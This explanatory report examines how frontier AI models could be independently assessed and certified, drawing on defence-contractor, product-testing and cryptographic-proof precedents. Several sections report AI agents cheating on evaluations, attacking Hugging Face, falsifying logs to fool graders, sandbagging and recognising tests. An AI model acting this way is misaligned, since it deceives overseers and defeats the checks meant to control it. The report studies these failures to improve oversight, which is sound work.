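In 2019, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the contractors it examined weren't consistently following the rules, including basic ones about strong passwords and multifactor authentication. In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP rated its own compliance at 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant it hired told it the following year that the correct score was −142. The company didn't correct its score until 2023, after the government had served it with a subpoena, and it paid $4.6 million in a settlement announced in 2025.

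Contractors were already liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from false claims. That threat evidently wasn't enough to prevent false scores when contractors could expect nobody to check them. Some were probably honest mistakes, since a small manufacturer may not understand all 110 requirements.

The department's answer, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), began to appear in contracts in November 2025. It keeps self-assessment where a mistake would do less damage:

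| Level | Information the contractor holds | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | An accredited outside assessor every three years, or the contractor itself for some contracts |
| 3 | The sensitive information that most needs protection | The government, after the contractor has passed an outside assessment |

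A senior official at the contractor must also affirm every year that the company still complies, so the scheme relies on self-attestation between outside assessments. The department expected well over half of the affected companies to need only the first level. Outside assessments under the second level were due to become widespread from November 2026, so it is too early to know how reliable they are. Contractors choose and pay their outside assessors, so an assessor could still win business by being lenient.

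The US Department of Defense's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a useful precedent for access to frontier models. A government could accept a trusted partner's own statement of compliance for a model with modest capabilities, require an outside assessment for a more dangerous one, and conduct the assessment itself for the few models that could help someone attack critical infrastructure. CMMC is a better precedent for certifying partners' cybersecurity than for certifying the models themselves, because the department had a settled list of 110 requirements before it asked anyone to certify compliance with them.

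### What has sustained product-safety testing

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the obvious example of successful certification. It began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in the 1890s, funded by fire insurers, who had to pay when a faulty product burned down a building. Manufacturers now choose and pay UL, the same arrangement that did so much damage in Gujarat. Yet the UL mark appears on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and retailers, insurers and regulators rely on it.

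Several things seem to keep this system fairly reliable. UL tests the product itself against a published standard, and its inspectors make unannounced visits to factories to check that later products match the one that passed. Competing laboratories can repeat a test. In the United States, much of the electrical equipment used at work needs approval from a laboratory that the federal workplace-safety agency recognises.

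People also find out when certified products fail. If a certified heater starts fires, customers complain, insurers receive claims and the manufacturer may have to recall it. UL works for thousands of manufacturers, so one client's fees matter much less to it than its reputation does. An evaluator with three AI developers as clients would lose a much larger share of its income if one of them left.

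The evidence for this success is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. The number of marks measures how widely companies use UL, but it is little evidence of how many dangerous products UL has kept off the market. UL Solutions, the company that now does the testing, employs one of the many co-authors of Brundage and colleagues' paper. Still, a certifier that was often wrong about electrical fires would have had trouble keeping insurers' confidence for more than a century.

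Brundage and colleagues note that product testing has also often needed regulatory mandates to reach every manufacturer. They are encouraged that demand for testing eventually produced enough qualified laboratories, though AI developers may not wait as long as product manufacturers did.

### How AI evaluators are chosen and paid

AI evaluators in late 2026 work under conditions closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one.

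| | Gujarat's new system | Product testing by UL | AI evaluation, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The researchers, at random | The manufacturer | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The manufacturer | Developers and philanthropists |
| Who checks the assessor | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings | Accreditors and the workplace-safety agency | Nobody routinely |
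| What a careless assessor risks | Lower pay and less future work | Government recognition and its reputation | Mainly its reputation |
| How mistakes come to light | Repeat measurements | Fires, complaints and recalls | Incidents, disclosures and some repeat tests |

AI evaluators are worse off than Gujarat's auditors were in one respect, because most AI developers can still refuse an evaluator and hire nobody, at least until Illinois's audits begin in 2028. A Gujarat factory that dismissed a strict auditor had to hire another, since the law required an audit.

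Evaluators' confidential contracts with developers also leave them little time. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluations rarely last more than a few weeks and often take only days. Developers sometimes update a model partway through, which invalidates the earlier results, or refuse to promise not to train future models on the test questions. OpenAI's terms for Apollo restrict what Apollo may publish from conversations with employees. These terms are unusual mainly because they are publicly known.

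An evaluator's other business with its client can matter as much as the evaluation fee. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from consulting for it, so a dispute over the accounts put both fees at risk. Anthropic's choice of Faculty raises a similar concern because of Anthropic's ties to Accenture. A licensing authority would be right to want someone else to examine the same evidence, though these ties don't show that Faculty will be lenient. California's AB 1405 restricts such ties from 2029 but still lets the developer choose and pay the evaluator.

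AI evaluators also have advantages over Gujarat's auditors. Several of the best known are nonprofits whose donors care about safety, and they work in public view, so an evaluator that missed a serious danger could lose donors and staff. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. Arthur Andersen failed as an auditor despite having one of the best-known names in accounting.

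As with licensed verifiers, a small market makes evaluators harder to punish. Scholl points out that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left, and the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the field of frontier AI evaluation probably employs only a few hundred people full-time. A regulator that banned one leading evaluator might lose a tenth of the available experts.

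### Other ways to pay evaluators

The common pool that Anthropic has endorsed could be a fund that hires evaluators itself, financed by a levy on developers. Even a small levy could support a much larger field of evaluators, since evaluation costs very little compared with training a frontier model. The fund could also set their fees high enough for thorough work, as Gujarat's fund did.

Whoever ran the fund would have the power that developers have now. If developers controlled its board, they could steer work away from their critics. If a government controlled it, evaluators might hesitate to fail a model that the government wanted released, or to pass one from a company it disliked. Independent trustees with fixed terms would help, but whoever appointed them might still influence the fund.

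Insurers are another possibility, and UL's early history is encouraging. An insurer that covers a developer's liabilities loses money if an evaluator misses a serious risk, so it has good reason to want an accurate report. But its losses stop at the policy limit, and the worst AI disasters would cost far more than any policy would cover. Insurers also have little experience with frontier AI comparable to the thousands of fires that fire insurers could learn from, and some have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies.

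Business customers could also pay for evaluations. A hospital or bank that depends on a model wants to know whether the model is reliable, and may have enough bargaining power to demand access for its own evaluator. However, each customer would prefer that someone else pay, and none has much reason to pay for tests of dangers that would mostly harm strangers.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these models because there is so little evidence about how well they work. That is a fair reason not to recommend who should pay evaluators, but how evaluators are chosen and how their work is rechecked are separate questions. The results from Gujarat are a reason to change all three together.

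Random assignment would need adjustment. Apollo specialises in deception and SecureBio in biological risks, so choosing from the whole field would often produce the wrong expert. A regulator could instead choose at random among groups qualified for each job. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor has a lot to learn about each client. A longer assignment gives the evaluator more time to become friendly with the developer, but the evaluator still couldn't lose the job by being strict.

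Making audits compulsory would stop developers from skipping them. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are only trying to satisfy a legal requirement, according to Jefferson Public Radio. This can make it harder for assessors to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Gujarat's compulsory audits support his point, because they were a formality for years, but they became much more accurate when someone started checking them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. This would be a cheap way to recheck audits if developers allowed it.

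### How far Gujarat's lessons apply to AI

Gujarat's system worked because two competent people with the same instrument would get roughly the same reading from the same chimney, so the researchers could calculate each auditor's accuracy and pay accordingly. But two expert teams attacking the same AI model might honestly reach different results because one of them thought of a better attack. A regulator that paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team might discourage them from trying unusual attacks.

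The colleges could also recheck hundreds of readings, but a frontier evaluator, like a licensed verifier, would assess too few models a year for anyone to learn much about its accuracy from rechecks.

Audits of whether a developer followed its own safety framework are much more like the factory audits, because each required test or approval either happened or didn't. A regulator could assign auditors to this work at random, pay them a fixed fee and have a second team recheck one file in five. Judging whether the framework is strict enough, or whether a model is too dangerous to release, takes more expertise and leaves more room for honest disagreement. For those questions, the evaluator's evidence and reasoning would be much more useful to a regulator than an accuracy score.

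## What an assessor must see and test

The value of an AI evaluator's conclusion depends on what the evaluator saw and what it had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits on this basis.

### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the assessor sees | What the assessor takes on trust | A conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
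| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety classifiers on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about its training and internal practices | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the assessor | Outsiders got the same results when they repeated the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure |
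| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Every model in full; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of hardware and premises | That nobody has found a completely new way around the checks | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat |

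For a licensing authority, the most important difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring contradictions between a company's policies and its documents, but largely takes the company's word that staff follow those policies. An AAL-1 certificate can therefore be useful evidence about a model, but it is weak evidence that the developer followed its own safety framework.

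At AAL-2, the auditor compares release checklists and decision records with the logs and with what staff say in interviews. This can reveal that a company was careless or reported only its most favourable test results. The auditor could still miss a problem in files it didn't sample, or a model the company never mentioned.

The upper levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, aren't yet feasible, mainly because it is hard to prove that a company is hiding nothing. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for how the company used its computing power, and Brundage and colleagues say the methods for this need more research. AAL-3 also requires continuous monitoring of the company's models, and someone other than the developer must pay the auditor. AAL-4 adds several audit teams with no shared dependencies, and laboratories would take some chips apart to look for tampering. In January 2026,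 Brundage and colleagues' best guess was that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

OpenAI's embedded assessors don't reach AAL-3 either, because each team has a limited assignment, while an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything. An authority that required AAL-3 today would have to refuse every licence, but it could reasonably ask for AAL-2.

### What each kind of access reveals

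Someone who tests a model through its public interface sees what customers get, doesn't need the developer's permission to publish, and can give others the means to repeat the test. The main drawback is that the tester can't tell whether the model itself declined a request or a separate classifier blocked the answer. If a classifier blocked it, anyone who gets past the classifier or steals the model's weights has a model that will help with the request.

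An assessor needs to test the model with its safeguards off, to learn how much harm it could do, and again with them on, to learn how much they reduce that harm.

Access to the model's internals can also help an assessor detect what researchers call sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A model that does badly on a test of bomb-making knowledge may lack the knowledge or may be sandbagging, and its answers may look the same in both cases. An assessor who can inspect the model's internal activity, or give it some extra training, has a better chance of finding a hidden ability. The reasoning that the model writes out before it answers can also reveal sandbagging.

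Training records can explain how a model came to behave as it does. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. An outsider could have tested the finished model for months without discovering this.

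Staff can tell an assessor what the records leave out. If a log shows that a manager approved a release on Friday evening, for example, staff might reveal that an important test was still running at the time.

For sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest a secure computing environment that protects both sides' secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Such an environment should also prevent the developer from watching the tests. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

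### What a clean test result shows

Suppose an assessor makes 300 dangerous requests and the safeguards block all of them. The safeguards could still fail about 1% of the time. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails in 1% of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is about 5%. The chance is even smaller at higher failure rates, so an assessor who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the same limit. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

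A 1% failure rate is high if attackers can keep trying. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A patient attacker could therefore still succeed against a safeguard like Fable 5's new classifier, which Anthropic says blocked one technique more than 99% of the time.

Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same request 100 times may just produce 100 refusals, but someone who learns from each refusal may do much better than the formula predicts. Anyone who finds a request that works can post it online for thousands of others to copy, and the safeguard may then fail most of the time until the developer notices.

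The assessor's own trials may not be independent either. Suppose its 300 requests are ten methods of attack, each reworded 30 times, and every version of a method succeeds or fails together. The assessor has run only ten independent trials, and more rewordings wouldn't add any. Up to 26% of such methods could still work. A report that gives only the number of requests can therefore make a narrow test look thorough. The reader also needs to know how many different methods the testers tried, how skilled they were and how long they had.

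### One model, three measurements

Even with plenty of trials, an assessor must decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete half the time. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

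The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
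|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

None of the scoring rules is obviously right. A customer who wants to know whether the model will do a job properly should count cheating as failure, which is METR's usual rule. But a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, so this rule could underestimate its abilities. Counting cheating as success probably overestimates them, since finding the answer to a long programming task is much easier than doing the programming.

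If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule for scoring cheating but covered under either of the other two. An assessor could truthfully certify that the model was below the limit, and the reader would not know that the result depended on how cheating was scored.

METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research weren't significantly beyond those of other leading models. It also concluded that the model didn't reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. For this it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. These are reasonable grounds, but the outside assessor's conclusion still rested partly on the developer's own results.

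METR disclosed all of this. It also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of two models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI gave its first account on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had much better access than most outside assessors get. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised. They also spoke to nine OpenAI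 researchers and took no payment from the company.

They couldn't question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart. Treating their test runs as independent trials would have been a serious mistake, because the agents were sharing methods and dividing up the work.

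The outsiders also gave a different explanation of the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mostly wanted to learn how the automated grader worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimately obtained. The evidence is somewhat mixed. An AI analysis of 100 agents classed about 60% as mainly interested in the grader and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The two motives were often hard to separate.

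Falsifying evidence can help an agent fool a grader, and some of these agents did it. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of the agent's actions. The investigators found only small experiments, but they acknowledge that more sophisticated forgeries would have been harder to detect. OpenAI said in its August report that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts may concern different logs. The investigators couldn't resolve the difference because they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published.

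Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report also left out the company's exact instructions to the agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't print them in full either, but reported that OpenAI told each agent to use one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. The transcripts showed that agents often knew they were breaking the rules. In a few cases an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

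#### How the investigators checked for missing evidence

The investigation was meant to take two days. By the end of the second day, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators suspected that many were missing. On their second visit, they picked messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. OpenAI repeated this check on a larger scale and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity.

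OpenAI then invited the investigators back a third time and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. When they traced another 100 random messages, they could identify the likely author of 99. They learned only during this third visit that agents had successfully falsified records. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have missed one of their most important findings.

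Any assessor could use this kind of check. If a developer hands over a folder of safety reviews, the assessor can pick releases at random from a separate list and see whether the folder contains a review for each. But the assessor needs that list and the right to ask for any missing reviews. In this case, the investigators depended on OpenAI's willingness to invite them back.

The completed investigation still has weaknesses. The AI agents that did much of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the attack and its planned fixes.

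An authority deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its next model would want to know about these subjects. Most of the public information about them comes from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. The company admits that an alert on 27 June led its staff to the agents' message board, and that they decided the test could continue. It also says its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in. The admission is easy to believe because it embarrasses the company, but someone outside OpenAI needs to test the claim about monitoring.

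METR has called for independent investigations to cover the causes of such incidents in training and whether the developer's fixes would work. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### Models that recognise a test

The agents that attacked Hugging Face thought hard about how OpenAI would grade them. They read the published paper describing the test and wrongly concluded that a grader would search their transcripts for cheating. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with them. OpenAI had selected transcripts from agents involved in the incident, so this figure isn't a rate for the models in general.

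Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but didn't report how often either occurred. A rate would help, but the assessor would also need to know whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it believes are real. In 300 trials, an assessor would expect to see one or two failures and report a failure rate of about 0.5%. Customers would experience a rate 20 times higher. Running more trials of the same kind would only make the assessor more confident in the wrong figure.

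Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes research by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models recognised that a test was meant to detect a particular bad action and deliberately took it. It also discusses a test in which Gemini 3 Pro broke an instruction to use only one tool after that tool had stopped working. This looked like deception, but it stopped when researchers told the model what to do if the tool failed. An assessor therefore can't assume that a model is more dangerous than its test results suggest. The assessor has to read the transcripts and sometimes repeat a test with clearer instructions.

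More realistic tests should help, as should comparing a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use. Reading the model's reasoning helps only while the model reasons openly. The Hugging Face agents showed little interest in disguising their thoughts, even as they worked on falsifying their actions. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says an assessor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether such a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour, and a normal evaluation before release doesn't provide that access.

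### When a certificate should lapse

The same model can behave very differently depending on the instructions and software around it. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request). A certificate for the version customers use would therefore be weak evidence about the version researchers use inside the company, where the incident happened.

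The certificate also has to name the model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. An assessor could have correctly certified every OpenAI product on sale in July 2026 without examining the model that did most of the damage. An authority therefore has good reason to ask about internal models too, even if its licence covers only outside customers.

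Developers can also change a product after it is certified. They might let the model browse the internet, relax a filter that blocks too many harmless questions, or send some requests to a cheaper model. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when one no longer holds. They would have slow-changing matters such as management reviewed once or twice a year, with another review after a major release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would check for changes in settings and everyday behaviour.

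At AAL-2 and above, auditors would also check that the model on sale is the one they tested, for example by comparing statistical patterns in its output. A cryptographic proof might eventually confirm this more reliably.

Not every update needs a full assessment. METR had concluded that small improvements on OpenAI's GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain serious risks. When it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extended that conclusion to the new model, provided that nothing had changed in architecture, training incentives or ability to act that would significantly affect the risk. It also measured the new model's time horizon, at about 2 hours 40 minutes. This is a sensible way to renew a certificate, although an outsider usually has to rely on the developer to disclose a change in training.

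Experts don't yet agree on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. An authority could start with a rule that a certificate lapses when the developer retrains the model, weakens a safeguard or gives the model a powerful new tool. For other changes, the developer would only need to notify the certifier. The certificate should also expire after a set number of months, in case nobody reports a change.

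### What a certificate must state

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to give its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. To be useful in a decision about access to a frontier model, a certificate should state at least the following:

- the exact claim the assessor checked, and any risks it left out
- the model version, safeguards, system prompt and tools it tested, and whether customers get the same combination
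- what access it asked for, what it received, what the developer refused, and how long it had
- which facts it took from the developer without checking, and how it looked for missing records
- how many trials it ran, how many different methods it used, how many trials failed, and the range of failure rates consistent with the results
- how it scored cheating and unclear results, and what the answer would have been under another reasonable rule
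- any signs that the model recognised the tests or held back, and what the assessor did about them
- who chose and paid the assessor, what other business it does with the developer, and who could edit or block its report
- the date of the assessment, the expiry date, and the changes that would end the certificate sooner
- who holds the underlying evidence, and who has the right to re-examine it

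## Whether cryptographic proof can stand in for an assessor

Readers of a certificate with all of these details still have to trust that the assessor tested the stated model and reported the results honestly. A developer could let readers repeat the tests, but for some tests that would mean handing over the model. Cryptographers are working on a way to generate a proof that a particular model got a particular score, which anyone can check without seeing the model's weights.

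These proofs rely on hashes, which are short strings that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and no one knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing them, and can't later claim to have meant a different model. A certificate that includes the hash applies to one exact set of weights, whereas a product name may cover several.

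### An audit in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and can issue digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone with the matching public key can check. The hardware company controls how the secret key gets into the machine, so a valid signature should mean that a statement came from a genuine enclave.

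Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit that works this way:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the code that asks and scores them.
2. The enclave starts up with published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement of which software is running, and the developer and auditor check it.
3. The developer encrypts the model so that only the enclave can read it, then uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test and its code.
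4. The enclave computes hashes of the model, test and code, runs the test, and produces a single score.
5. The hardware signs a statement linking the hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. The relying party checks the signature with the hardware company's public key and compares the hashes with the ones it expected.

The developer never sees the test questions, the auditor never sees the model's weights, and the relying party doesn't have to take either one's word for the score. But a customer who hasn't seen the test gets only its hash, and has to trust the regulator's judgement that the test was good.

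Schnabl and colleagues tested the design in Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that they compressed to fit in the enclave. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with those of the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU).

| | Compressed model in the enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% correct | 58.9% correct |
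| Summarisation, similarity to a reference text | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat, share of toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Speed | 1.84 tokens per second | 202 tokens per second |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost arose because Amazon's enclaves couldn't use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times with a GPU that supports enclaves.

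The hardware has since improved. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes enclaves that cover several GPUs and encrypt the links between them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and three other organisations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind for a proprietary frontier-class model. The partners test a Gemini Flash Lite model in a GPU enclave with questions that Google can't see, and therefore can't train on.

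Flash Lite is one of Google's lighter models. The most powerful models have weights that take up several terabytes, and enclaves were generally still impractical for them in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting on verifying AI development.

#### Who guards the enclave

In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks that extract secrets from enclaves by inserting a device between a computer's memory and its slots. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both exploit the way current enclaves encrypt memory, and fixing this requires changing the processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's security model for its GPU enclaves does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. An attacker who obtained a signing key could sign results for a test that never took place.

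The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so *TEE Anchor* considers closely guarded data centres safer. This may reassure a developer worried about thieves, but it is less reassuring to an authority checking that developer, because the developer may own the data centre and employ the guards. Google's pilot, for example, used Google's own cloud. Nothing suggests that Google would tamper with the results, but a sceptical authority would want the enclave in a building that someone else controls.

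Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several companies, so that each relying party can choose which signature to trust. But a flaw in any one enclave could then leak the model and the test.

### Proofs without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) applies this idea to model evaluation. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash, and runs the model on a public set of test inputs. A program called a prover then produces a proof that the committed weights give those outputs. The developer packages the proofs with the overall score, and anyone can check them.

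Running a language model is mostly multiplication and addition, so the prover can write the calculation as a set of equations. The checker tests combinations of these equations at random points that the prover couldn't predict. A false calculation would almost certainly fail these tests, so the checker doesn't need to repeat the whole calculation or trust a chip maker.

Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. One earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves about 110 tokens of the same model per second, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system for models of about 32 billion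 parameters that can handle much longer texts. The figures below are the developers' own, and those for FlashProve were reported by Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Infobae.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters |
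| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second for a 4,096-token text |
| Overhead compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times the running time |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 135 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
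| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overheads aren't directly comparable, because Solberg measured against a purpose-built engine. Sable's overhead is about 90 times when measured against a faster commercial-style setup. A 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. About 19,000 such proofs would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

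FlashProve can handle a model with a parameter count approaching frontier scale, but not the work that frontier models do. Its limit of 1,024 tokens is less than two pages of text, and a model trying to break into a network could produce far more. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default proves only the next token after a given text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other developer currently plans to deploy it.

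Both systems also prove results about a modified copy of the model. Ordinary GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. The provers avoid this by using a version that works only with whole numbers. In one test, Sable's version and the original agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on general benchmarks. But similar average scores don't guarantee that the copy will refuse the same dangerous requests.

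### What the two methods prove

| | Audit in an enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The stated code ran the stated test on the model with this hash and produced this score | The committed model, in its whole-number version, gives these outputs for these inputs |
| Assumed about hardware | The maker is honest and has protected its keys, and nobody has exploited a flaw or tampered with the machine | Nothing special |
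| Assumed about software and mathematics | The encryption is sound and the published enclave software works as intended | The cryptography is sound and the checking program follows it correctly |
| Assumed about the test | It measures the right thing, and the model behaves in the test as it would in use | The same |

The software assumption is significant. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's team wrote computer-checkable formal proofs of important properties of FlashProve's protocol, but does not guarantee that the paper, the formal version and the working code all match.

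Neither method shows that the published score was the developer's only attempt. A developer could test ten versions of a model, publish the proof for the best one and delete the rest. A public log would prevent this only if every run had to appear in it.

### Is the tested model the one customers get?

A developer could pass the test with one model and serve another. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company might save money by doing so, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely, letting the model reason less, or reusing an old answer. An attacker inside the company could also swap the model without the developer's knowledge.

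The last stage of Schnabl and colleagues' design deals with this by also serving customers from an enclave. The enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the public log and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the prompt and the audit score.

Cryptographic proof works less well if the developer had to compress the model for the audit. An enclave can do the compression and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one, but that statement doesn't show that the two models behave alike. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU, though its shorter context may also have contributed.

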